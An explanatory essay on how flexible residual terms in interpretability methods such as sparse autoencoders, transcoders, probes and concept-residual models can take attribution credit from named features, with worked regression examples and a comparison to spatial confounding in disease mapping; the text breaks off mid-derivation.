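# When flexible residual terms take credit from interpretable features in model explanations

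## What a residual term is and what it means to take credit

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms that a person can check. Many explanations describe part of the network's activity with named features, such as "round" or "written in French", and put everything else into a leftover term. Researchers call this term a residual, an error, a side channel or dark matter, depending on the method. Few people try to interpret it, but its contents partly determine how important the named features appear.

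*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether a picture shows an apple. It computes scores for the concepts "round" and "size", and it also has an unlabelled channel that happens to carry texture. If texture is the easier cue, that channel fits the training pictures quickly, and the part of the model that uses "round" and "size" stops learning. The finished classifier identifies apples correctly, but the measured importance of "round" is small, even if it would have been large in the same training run without texture.

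This is how a residual takes credit from a feature. When roundness and texture occur together in the pictures, either could account for the same labels, but the explanation credits texture.

### Four ways of making the split

The common form is a sum:

output or activation = interpretable part + residual term

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given input. For the apple classifier, the left-hand side is the score for "apple". Barbiero and colleagues write the sum as f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z), where c(z) is the concept scores, F is a simple function that a person can follow, and r is a function with no such restriction.

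**Sparse autoencoders** split an activation into a reconstruction and an error. Researchers use them because networks appear to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it would explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and the methods that grew out of it. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients called latents, z = σ(Ux + b), most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up learned directions, each scaled by its latent, x̂ = Dz + c. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ and also limits the number of active latents, through a penalty or a fixed cap. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines the reconstruction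 error as x minus x̂, so the reconstruction and the error always add up to exactly x, however poor the autoencoder is.

**Transcoders** have nearly the same architecture as autoencoders but don't reproduce their own input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a wide, sparse layer to predict the output of one of a language model's MLP sublayers, the block of ordinary neurons inside each layer, from that sublayer's input. The loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a penalty on the total activation of the transcoder's features, and the residual is MLP(x) − TC(x). Transcoders make connections between features simple, because the direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same word position is its activation times a fixed number that can be computed from the weights.

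*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant whose features write to all later layers, and draws the computation behind a single answer as a graph. The graph matches the model's output only if it includes the errors. These appear as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs, so they "pop out of nowhere".

A **probe** is a classifier trained to predict a labeled property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the classifier is linear, its weights form a direction w, and every activation splits into a piece along w, which the label names, and a residual perpendicular to it. The named piece has one dimension and the residual may have thousands, so the residual is nearly the whole activation.

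**Concept models** build the split into the network. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes an encoder that maps the input to scores for human-labelled concepts and a label predictor that computes the output from those scores. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so many designs add a residual channel, a path to the output that does not pass through the labelled concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) writes such a model as y = f(g(x), r(x)), where g gives the concepts and r is the channel. One of the paper's datasets, CIFAR-100, has 100 image classes in 20 groups of five. If the concepts name only the group, perfect concept scores still leave five candidates and an accuracy of 20 per cent, so the channel has to supply the information that tells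 the five apart. The function f need not be a sum, so the additive form is a special case of these models.

(The "residual stream" of a language model, the running total to which every layer adds its output, is a different thing. It is one of the activations that these methods split.)

### Fitted residuals and remainders

The channel of a concept model is a fitted residual, meaning it has its own parameters, which training adjusts so that the output matches the target. In the other three methods, the residual is a remainder, which has no parameters and is what is left after subtracting the interpretable part.

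A fitted residual competes with the features through the training signal. Suppose F + r has to match a target y under squared error. Each update to F is proportional to F + r − y, the error of the whole model. Once texture has brought that error close to zero, F gets almost no signal, even if it has not yet learned about roundness. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single sidechannel neuron encodes the class label. A linear layer on top of it is perfectly legible but shows only that the prediction comes from that neuron.

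The training scheme affects where this competition happens. Zabounidis and colleagues block the task's gradient from reaching the concept layer, so the channel cannot change what the "round" score means. But the label predictor still learns from the concepts and the channel at the same time, and its weights can favour the channel.

A remainder cannot take credit from a feature in this way. What it contains depends on the restrictions placed on the interpretable part, such as how sparse the latents had to be, how many there were, and which labels the annotators supplied. If the restrictions are tight, the remainder can contain a good deal that the network uses. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions for this, and finds that a feature missing from the dictionary can stay in the error indefinitely if it varies widely while the dictionary's latents are off.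 Ameisen and colleagues found a practical example when a model refused a request for malware typed in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from.

How to check a low number for a feature depends on whether the residual term is fitted or is a remainder. If it is fitted, the natural check is to retrain without it and see whether the feature's role grows. If it is a remainder, the natural check is to enlarge the dictionary or add labels and see what comes out of the error. Some sparse dictionaries are trained alongside a dense term, which is also a fitted residual, so the distinction depends on how the method is designed.

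### Three kinds of credit

Credit can mean a coefficient, a share of the output, or the effect of an intervention. A cut-down apple classifier is enough to separate them:

score = 2 × round + 1 × texture

The model outputs "apple" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. For one photograph, round is 0.5 and texture is 3, so the score is 1 + 3 = 4.

| Kind of credit | Round | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 1 |
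| Share of the score | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Change in the answer when set to zero | none | none |

The importance of round and texture depends on the measure. Round has twice texture's coefficient but only a third of its share. Removing either one doesn't change the answer, because the other alone keeps the score above 0.5.

All of these rows are valid. A coefficient is a change in score per unit, so it depends on the units. If texture is recorded in hundredths, its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.01 and every prediction stays the same. A share is a part of one particular prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this division attribution and note that every such method needs a reference point. Under the property they call completeness, the shares add up to the prediction minus the prediction at that reference point. Texture contributes 3 to the score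 above when measured from zero, but it would contribute nothing when measured from the average photograph if that photograph also had a texture value of 3.

Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone altered the feature from outside. They say that most attribution methods compute associations and support causal conclusions only under assumptions that papers seldom state.

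**Ablation** means removing a component and recording how the output changes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes zero ablation, which sets the component to zero, from mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset. Debot and Marra ablate a whole residual channel by replacing its value with one that does not depend on the input.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

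Ablation and patching can disagree about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an ablation that acts on the weights, that the two techniques measure generally unrelated quantities, and traces one such disagreement to redundancy. Round and texture are redundant in this way. Setting either to zero changes nothing, so an experimenter who only ablates would call both components dispensable. But copying either value from the apple photograph into a photograph of a brick, where both are zero, changes the answer to "apple", so an experimenter who only patches would call each component sufficient.

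Researchers can intervene on residuals as well as features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats each latent and each reconstruction error as a node in one graph. It estimates how much patching a node between prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" would shift the model's preference between "is" and "are". Features and errors then receive credit in the same units, but the comparison is still uneven because a latent is one number and an error node is an entire vector.

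The usual intervention in a concept model is to set a concept score by hand and recompute the output. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) specifies that this updates only the path through the concepts, while the side channel keeps the value it predicted from the input. If the side channel also encodes roundness, setting the "round" score to zero doesn't remove that information, so the measured effect understates how much the output depends on the fruit being round.

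Probes call for particular care because they yield a coefficient. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) breaks down the gap between the change a probe implies and the change an intervention produces. One component is an omitted-variable term, which arises because the pattern a probe picks up includes whatever varies along with the property, and an edit may move only part of that pattern. The gap can be wide. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that ablating components that fed only the probe made its score collapse but rarely changed the model's answer. Shi and colleagues accordingly grade claims about features on six levels. Showing that a feature can be read from an activation ranks near the bottom, and showing that intervening on the feature changes behaviour ranks fifth.

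### Credit that belongs to the residual

Conversely, features can receive credit that belongs to the residual term. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing a missing feature into the latent of a correlated one. In a toy test with two features and one latent, where the rarer feature occurred only together with the more common one, the latent aligned mainly with the more common feature, but its alignment with the rarer one was still about a quarter as strong. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* similarly shows that if "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, the best dictionary with a "dog" feature has to mix the labrador direction into it, however different the two directions are. An explanation then credits "dog" with effects that come from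 "labrador", which has no latent of its own.

(Credit can move between two features too, with no residual involved. A latent for New York may fire in place of the general latent for American cities, a failure known as absorption.)

In concept models, the equivalent is called leakage. Zabounidis and colleagues define it as information passing between the concepts and the channel in either direction. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it for the concept scores. A "round" score leaks if it helps to predict "apple" better than the true answer to "is it round?" would. He argues that some leakage is useful. If a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody labelled "scales", information about scales must reach the output some other way, or the model loses accuracy. This is a fair defence of leakage for prediction but a weaker one for explanation, because a leaky "round" score can be accurate and useful while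 part of the importance it receives comes from something other than roundness.

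## Why shared variation can be assigned either way

A linear regression with two groups of inputs has the same problem as the apple classifier, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Write the model as

y = Xb + Zg + noise

Here y is the list of values to predict, one for each example. X is a table with a row for each example and a column for each named feature, and b lists the features' coefficients. Z is a second table whose columns are the quantities the residual term can use, and g lists their coefficients. When the residual term is flexible, Z has many columns.

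Suppose that Z can reproduce X, so that X = ZA for some matrix A. Take any vector d, add it to b, and subtract Ad from g. The new prediction is

X(b + d) + Z(g − Ad) = Xb + Zg + (X − ZA)d = Xb + Zg

because X − ZA is zero. Every choice of d gives different coefficients and the same predictions. If roundness and texture have equal values in every photograph, then 2 × round + 1 × texture gives the same scores as 3 × texture, and also the same scores as 100 × round − 97 × texture. The data settle the sum of the two coefficients but not the coefficient of roundness, which is therefore not identifiable. More photographs don't help unless roundness and texture differ in some of them.

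Partial overlap is more common. Suppose the true score is round + texture, where each cue has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The score then has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. A regression on roundness alone explains 1.9² / 3.8, or 95 per cent, of that variance, as does a regression on texture alone. Each cue adds only 5 per cent to what the other explains. The remaining 90 per cent is shared, so giving roundness a percentage requires a rule for dividing the shared variation.

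### Three allocation rules

One rule is to fit the features first, by regressing y on X alone, and give the residual term whatever is left. In the example, roundness gets 95 per cent of the variance and a coefficient of 1.9, though its true coefficient is 1. The extra 0.9 comes from texture, which rises by 0.9 on average when roundness rises by 1. In general, the expected estimate is the true b plus (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀZg. The added term is zero if the residual term's columns have no effect of their own or don't correlate with the features. Otherwise, more data does not remove it.

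A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error follows the features-first rule because it is what remains after the features' contribution is subtracted. Restricted spatial regression, which the next section covers, builds the same rule into a statistical model. But nothing in the data favours fitting the features first. Fitting the residual first is just as easy, and gives texture the 1.9 and the 95 per cent.

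Another rule is to fit b and g together by least squares, with no penalties. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem describes what b then depends on. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, states and proves it. In the notation used here, the steps are:

1. Regress X on Z and keep what Z cannot reproduce. Call it X̃.
2. Regress y on Z and keep what is left. Call it ỹ.
3. Regress ỹ on X̃. The coefficients are exactly the b of the joint fit.

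For the apples, X̃ and ỹ are both round − 0.9 × texture, so the coefficient of roundness is 1, the correct value. Ding points out that the theorem is pure linear algebra and holds whatever process produced the data. The joint fit estimates b only from the part of the features that the residual term cannot reproduce, so the shared variation does not affect the estimate.

This makes b unbiased if the model is right. Ding's textbook, *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), shows that least squares gives the true coefficients on average if the relationship is linear and the errors have a mean of zero. The cost is variance. For a single feature and errors of equal variance σ², the variance of its estimated coefficient is

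σ² / (n × var(x) × (1 − R²))

where n is the number of examples and R² is the share of the feature's variance that Z can reproduce. A residual with an R² of 0.81, as in the apple example, multiplies the variance by 5.3. At 0.99 the factor is 100, so the analyst needs a hundred times as many examples for the same precision. At 1, X̃ is zero and the formula breaks down. Adding a column to Z can raise R² on the data at hand but never lower it, and once Z has as many independent columns as there are examples, it can reproduce any feature at all. An unpenalised joint fit is therefore not much use with a very flexible residual, even though it is the only one of these rules that is unbiased when both parts matter.

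Neural networks usually have too many parameters for this rule, and engineers often add a penalty on the size of the parameters, called weight decay, which turns the rule into a joint fit with penalties. This fit selects the pair (b, g) with the smallest penalty from the many that predict equally well.

### A worked example

Let the target be the feature itself, y = x, with a variance of 1 and no noise. The residual term contains k exact copies of x. The fit minimises

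average squared error + 0.4 × sum of the squared coefficients

The k + 1 columns are identical, so at the minimum they all have the same coefficient c. Together they predict (k + 1)c times x. Raising one coefficient a little reduces the squared error at a rate of 2(1 − (k + 1)c) and increases the penalty at a rate of 2 × 0.4c. Setting the two equal gives

c = 1 / (k + 1.4)

| Copies of x in the residual | Feature's coefficient | Residual's total effect | Total fitted effect |
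|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

(The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The feature completely determines the target in all three rows. Yet its coefficient falls by a factor of eight as the residual grows, while the model's total gets closer to the correct value of 1. Someone who compared these models by accuracy would choose the last, in which the feature looks almost irrelevant.

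The residual receives more of the shared effect because it can spread that effect over many parameters. If k copies together produce a total effect s, each has a coefficient of s/k, and the penalty is 0.4 × k × (s/k)² = 0.4s²/k. Ten copies therefore incur a tenth of the penalty that one copy would for the same effect. As a result, the fit assigns k times as much of the effect to the residual as to the feature. If the residual's parameters were also penalized less heavily than the feature's, the imbalance would grow in proportion.

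Weakening the penalty reduces the shrinkage of the total effect but doesn't change the feature's share of it, because any penalty, however weak, breaks the tie in the same proportion. As the penalty approaches zero, the total effect approaches 1, but the feature's coefficient beside ten copies approaches 1/11, which is still about 0.09.

The form of the penalty matters more. Under a penalty on absolute values, which many sparse autoencoders use for their latents, k coefficients of s/k incur the same total penalty as one coefficient of s. In the example, that leaves the split between the feature and its copies undetermined, so small differences in scale decide it. If only the residual is penalized, the feature gets all the credit, because using the copies adds to the penalty without improving the fit. If only the feature is penalized, its coefficient is zero. An engineer can therefore obtain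 any answer from 0 to 1 by changing the penalty, without changing the data.

Penalties also affect the residual when it is calculated as a remainder. With no copies, the feature's coefficient is 0.71, so subtracting the fitted part from y leaves 0.29x. The remainder then contains part of a feature that the interpretable part already includes.

### How faster learning has a similar effect

Training without any penalty can produce the same split. Gradient descent starts with initial coefficients, here all zero, and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the error. The feature and its exact copies receive the same update at every step, so their coefficients rise together until they sum to 1, when the error is zero and learning stops. The feature's coefficient ends at 1/2 with one copy and at 1/11 with ten. It also ends at 1/11 with a single copy whose learning rate is ten times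 higher.

Extra parameters tend to speed up learning. One step of gradient descent changes the combined output of ten copies of a feature ten times as much as the output of a single feature. A neural residual usually has far more parameters than the interpretable part, so it tends to move faster at the same learning rate. It then leaves the interpretable features little error to learn from, as texture did in the apple classifier.

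With partial overlap, gradient descent reaches the correct coefficients, but it can take a long time. Let y = x again, and let the residual have one column z, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x and no effect of its own. The correct coefficients are 1 for x and 0 for z. The error depends much more on the sum of the two coefficients than on their difference, so gradient descent learns the sum 19 times as fast. Early in training, both coefficients are therefore close to 0.5. The model already explains about 95 per cent of the variance in y, but z gets about half of the credit, measured by coefficients, despite having no effect on y. An engineer who stops training when accuracy levels off would get roughly this model.

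### The argument that interpretability tasks often lack a unique answer

Several recent papers argue that this kind of ambiguity affects interpretability in general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons, they found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

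The paper reports a similar result for probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative much better than chance, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network on any layer. Comparing a finding with random networks catches many false discoveries, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

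To make this precise, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- a distribution μ over queries about the network, such as "what is the output for this input?" or "what would it be with this activation set to zero?"
- a set E of admissible explanations, such as linear probes or circuits, meaning parts of the network that carry out a behaviour
- a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's

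The risk of an explanation e is its average error over queries drawn from μ, L(e) = E[D(network's answer, explanation's answer)]. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore.

The two-block regression fits this template. E is the set of all pairs (b, g), the queries are requests for predictions on the observed data, and D is the squared error. When Z can reproduce X, many pairs tie for the lowest risk.

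The paper distinguishes two sources of ties. In underspecification, many explanations fit the same observations, and the paper recommends restricting E, for example with a penalty. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several mechanisms that would each suffice, and the paper recommends asking more queries, usually interventions. Its example is a network that copies a binary input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly when B is set to zero, and the same is true of a circuit with only B when A is set to zero. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't break the tie. But if an experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, and the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit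 with both nodes.

The proposed remedy is mostly about reporting. Researchers would state the three choices, report how much error the best explanation still makes, and compare it with suitable random networks. If the evidence supports a class of explanations, they would report the class instead of one member. They would also report how much the result varies with the data, the random seed and the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives some support for this last request. It varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found that evidence for circuits did not hold up.

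Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach a similar position from causal inference. They ask researchers to name the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the interventions they can perform, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses their evidence cannot tell apart). An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in that class. In the regression, the total Xb + Zg is identifiable, but b is not.

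Joshi and colleagues also use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. If a probe on an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request, that is evidence of an association. If changing the activation leads to more refusals, that is evidence of the intervention's effect under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues partly blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, since a verb such as "encodes" can sound causal when the writer doesn't intend it to.

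This paper is more specific than the other about when data can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. It describes a sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ. Given enough variety in the pairs, the autoencoder can recover concepts such as sentiment up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. As with roundness and texture, the solution is to find examples in which one changes without the other.

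Both proposals would improve practice, but a unique answer can still be a poor one. The penalised fit in the worked example has a single minimum, so it meets the formal definition of identifiability once the penalty is part of the task. Yet that minimum gives the feature 0.71 or 0.09, depending on how many copies the residual contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges the general point and asks readers to treat a restriction on E as an assumption instead of a finding. A paper that uses a coefficient to assign credit should therefore also report how large the residual was and how training penalised it.

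### What interventions settle

One could reply that networks are easier to study than most other systems. An experimenter can set any activation to any value, whereas a statistician can't raise a county's altitude while holding its rainfall fixed. There is also no noise to average away. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) models a network as a deterministic causal system, in which the same input and intervention always produce the same output.

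The reply works well for a finished model with separate paths. In a concept model that adds a roundness score to a residual channel, the two vary together in the training data, but the experimenter can change the score and leave the channel alone. One such measurement gives the score's coefficient exactly, as would reading the weights. Interventions can also show that a network ignores a property that a probe easily detects.

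However, the measurement describes only the model that training happened to produce. In the worked example with ten copies, an experimenter would correctly measure 0.09, but no intervention on that model would reveal that the same feature gets 0.71 when it is trained alone. Whether 0.09 is the right number depends on its use. A doctor can use it to predict how far the output will move if they correct a concept score. A scientist who wants to know how much the concept has to do with the target would need to retrain the model with a different residual, or none.

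### What interventions leave open

Interventions don't determine which directions in an activation should count as features. Joshi and colleagues show this for an autoencoder, where applying any invertible transformation after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A latent for speech and a latent for music can therefore become two latents that each mix speech and music. Sparsity rules out many of these alternatives but doesn't guarantee that only one is left. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists as one assumption behind sparse autoencoders that the dictionary matches the network's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them.

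The basis also affects the result of an intervention, because it determines what the analyst holds fixed. Suppose a network outputs round + texture. If the residual is texture, setting roundness to zero lowers the output by the value of round. The analyst could instead define the residual as texture − round, the texture beyond what roundness predicts. The output is then 2 × round + residual, and setting roundness to zero with this residual held fixed lowers the output by twice as much. Both experiments can be run on the same network, and both give correct results.

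Sparse autoencoders add a further difficulty because later layers receive only the activation, which is the sum of the reconstruction and the error. If an analyst moves part of a latent's contribution into the error, the activation doesn't change, so no experiment on the later layers can detect the move. Experiments can measure how a given vector affects the output, but the analyst has to choose whether to assign that vector to the latent or to the error.

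**Redundant copies.** In the network with nodes A and B, enough interventions reveal the whole mechanism but not how to divide the credit between the nodes. Removing either node alone changes nothing, as with round and texture in the cut-down classifier. Giving each node half the credit is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the network makes it correct.

Finding such copies is also hard when experimenters patch one component at a time, as they usually do. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse a component A that feeds a component B. Patching A lets B recompute its value from A, while patching B leaves A at its normal value. If B depends linearly on A, these experiments only test points on two lines in the plane of possible values, so they can't detect any interaction that is zero on both lines. Among interactions described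 by polynomials of degree three or less, the undetectable ones make up 30.0 per cent of the dimensions of the space for two components and 71.4 per cent for five. Patching components jointly makes these interactions detectable.

Real networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found no interaction of this kind that single patches missed completely, but in 171 of them the interaction they had predicted was more than ten times as visible under joint patching as under single patching. They also ran the missing joint experiment on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to". In the median run, changing an earlier attention head changed the effect of a later one by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size. So effects measured one at a time can hold fairly well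 when components are changed together, at least in that circuit, though the researchers call the result exploratory.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the strongest evidence that many explanations can pass the same intervention tests. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could correspond to each algorithm's internal steps, testing every placement by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

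The number of explanations rose steeply with network size and fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. These were toy networks, and a language model that performs thousands of tasks may leave less room for alternatives. But the researchers argue, fairly, that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, is more optimistic. It notes that researchers often can't tell whether a mechanism they've found is sufficient or one of several working together, but counts this among the open challenges rather than the fundamental barriers.

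**Edits outside the training distribution.** To separate a feature from its copy, an experimenter has to create a state in which they differ. If the two always matched in training, that state is new to the network. Suppose three models output the minimum, the average and the maximum of roundness and texture. Their outputs are identical when the two values are equal, as they are in every training photograph. If roundness is lowered from 1 to 0 while texture stays at 1, the output falls to 0 in the first model, falls to 0.5 in the second, and stays at 1 in the third. The intervention therefore gives roundness all, half or none of the credit, depending entirely on how the model extrapolates beyond its training data.

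In large networks, an artificial state may also activate a path that is normally inactive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* lists the absence of such dormant paths as an assumption of activation patching that researchers seldom state.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response, which is to stop looking for a unique explanation and accept any that helps people predict and control the network. By that standard, the three models above are interchangeable for scoring ordinary photographs. But the choice between them matters to someone who plans to correct a wrong roundness score by hand, because the correction works fully in one model and does nothing in another.

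## The same problem in spatial statistics

Statisticians who map disease ran into this problem long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. They want to know whether a covariate, such as income or smoking, is associated with the rate of a disease across the districts of a country. Neighbouring districts tend to have similar rates for reasons nobody has measured, such as diet. A plain regression ignores this and usually reports too much certainty, because ten neighbouring districts carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The standard remedy is a spatial random effect, a term that gives each district its own adjustment and favours similar adjustments for neighbours:

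y = Xb + γ + noise

Here X holds the covariates, b their coefficients, and γ one adjustment for each district. In a common version, the intrinsic conditional autoregressive (ICAR) model, the penalty on γ is proportional to the sum of (γᵢ − γⱼ)² over all pairs of neighbouring districts. The penalty is therefore smaller when γ changes gradually across the map than when it changes abruptly.

γ is a fitted residual with one free parameter for each district, so it can fit any pattern across districts. Without the penalty, the data could not identify b.

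### Covariates that lost their effect

In a 1993 analysis of lung cancer in Sardinia, Clayton, Bernardinelli and Montomoli found that a spatial term can change the coefficient of a covariate with its own spatial pattern. They called this "confounding by location". Urdangarin, Goicoa and Ugarte (2022), in *Evaluating recent methods to overcome spatial confounding*, interpret this as meaning that location can act as a confounder when the covariate and the disease have similar spatial patterns, so a change in the coefficient is to be expected. Later papers often cite the Sardinian study as evidence that spatial models can increase bias. Donegan objects that these papers attribute their own critique to Clayton and colleagues.

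Reich, Hodges and Zadnik drew wide attention to the effect in 2006. They modelled the number of stomach cancer cases in each of Slovenia's 194 municipalities from 1995 to 2001, using a standardised score of socioeconomic status. In a plain Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, the score had a coefficient of −0.137, or about 13 per cent fewer cases for each standard deviation increase in status. When they added a spatial random effect, the coefficient shrank to −0.022, or about 2 per cent fewer cases, and its variance rose from 0.0004 to 0.0016.

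Khan and Calder (2019) refitted the data in *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods* and reported 95 per cent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The coefficient was −0.137 (−0.175 to −0.098) without a spatial term and −0.018 (−0.096 to 0.065) with an ICAR spatial term. Most readers would conclude from the first analysis that poorer municipalities have more stomach cancer, and from the second that there is no clear association. Hodges and Reich (2010) used the same data as a warning in *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love*. They believed that the spatial term had biased the coefficient and exaggerated its uncertainty.

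The size of the drop varies between analyses. Urdangarin and colleagues got −0.035 with a spatial term, and their interval also includes zero. But *Spatial Confounding*, a review by Pim, Prates and Carvalho (2026), describes only a moderate drop in the same data, which does not overturn the plain regression's conclusion. Differences in the priors, which set the penalty on the spatial term, may explain some of the variation.

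Sørbye, Illian and colleagues (2017), in *Careful prior specification avoids incautious inference for log-Gaussian Cox point processes*, show how much the priors can matter. They related the positions of two tree species in a Panamanian rainforest, 1,461 trees of one and 2,027 of the other, to covariates such as soil nutrients. All the covariates they selected were significant in the model without a random field. When they added one, which covariates remained significant depended on how large the prior allowed the field to be. They recommend showing how the estimates change over a range of settings instead of looking for a single best one.

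### Why broad patterns count for less

A map can be written as a sum of patterns that run from broad (one half of the country against the other) to fine (each district against its neighbours). Let xₖ and yₖ be the amounts of pattern k in the covariate and in the outcome. For a linear model with one covariate, the plain regression estimates

b = Σ xₖyₖ / Σ xₖ²

and the spatial model estimates

b = Σ wₖxₖyₖ / Σ wₖxₖ²

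The weights come from an analysis by Dupont, Marques and Kneib (2023), which Pim and colleagues summarise:

wₖ = λαₖ / (1/σ² + λαₖ)

Here αₖ measures how rough pattern k is, λ is the strength of the penalty, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights rise from near 0 for broad patterns to near 1 for fine ones. The spatial model therefore estimates the coefficient mostly from differences between neighbours.

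If the outcome were an exact multiple of the covariate, every pattern would give the same coefficient, so the weights would make no difference. The spatial term would take no credit from the covariate, because the covariate has no penalty of its own. The coefficient shrinks when the association is strong in the broad patterns but not in the fine ones. This seems to have happened in Slovenia, where Pim and colleagues found that socioeconomic status contributed mainly through the broad patterns and negligibly through the fine ones.

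### Two meanings of spatial confounding

Researchers use the term "spatial confounding" for two different problems, and each calls for a different response.

**Collinearity** is a property of the fitted model. The covariate and the random effect both vary smoothly over the map, so they can explain the same variation even without a hidden cause. If the unexplained spatial pattern is unrelated to the covariate, the plain and spatial estimates are both right on average, but they can differ substantially in any one dataset. Urdangarin and colleagues credit Hodges and Reich with showing that a random effect can change the coefficient even when the unobserved covariates are orthogonal to the observed one.

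**An unmeasured spatial cause** is a real influence on the outcome that varies by place and is missing from the data. Suppose that a regional diet raises the risk of stomach cancer and is more common in poorer regions. A regression without a spatial term then credits poverty with some of the diet's effect. Adding a spatial term can account for the diet, and the poverty coefficient then becomes smaller and more accurate.

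So the drop in the Slovenian coefficient could be the loss of a real association or the removal of a spurious one. Urdangarin and colleagues report that Gilbert and colleagues divide the problem more finely, into four phenomena. Their division adds the bias that smoothing introduces and the difficulty of studying any covariate that varies smoothly.

Outside knowledge sometimes helps show whether a spatial term has taken credit from a covariate. Pim and colleagues regressed lung cancer in Pennsylvania counties on the share of residents who smoke. The association was strong, but adding a spatial random effect weakened it, possibly enough for its interval to include zero. Since smoking causes lung cancer, the spatial term probably took credit that belonged to smoking, though county averages are a crude measure of who smoked. Few covariates have such strong independent evidence of an effect.

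### Spatial scale and bias

In *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias and Precision of Spatial Regression*, Paciorek (2010) showed that a spatial term reduces the bias from an unmeasured cause only if the covariate varies at a finer scale than that cause.

The weights above show why. Suppose that the outcome is b times the covariate plus a hidden cause, so that yₖ = bxₖ + zₖ. Substituting this into the spatial estimate gives

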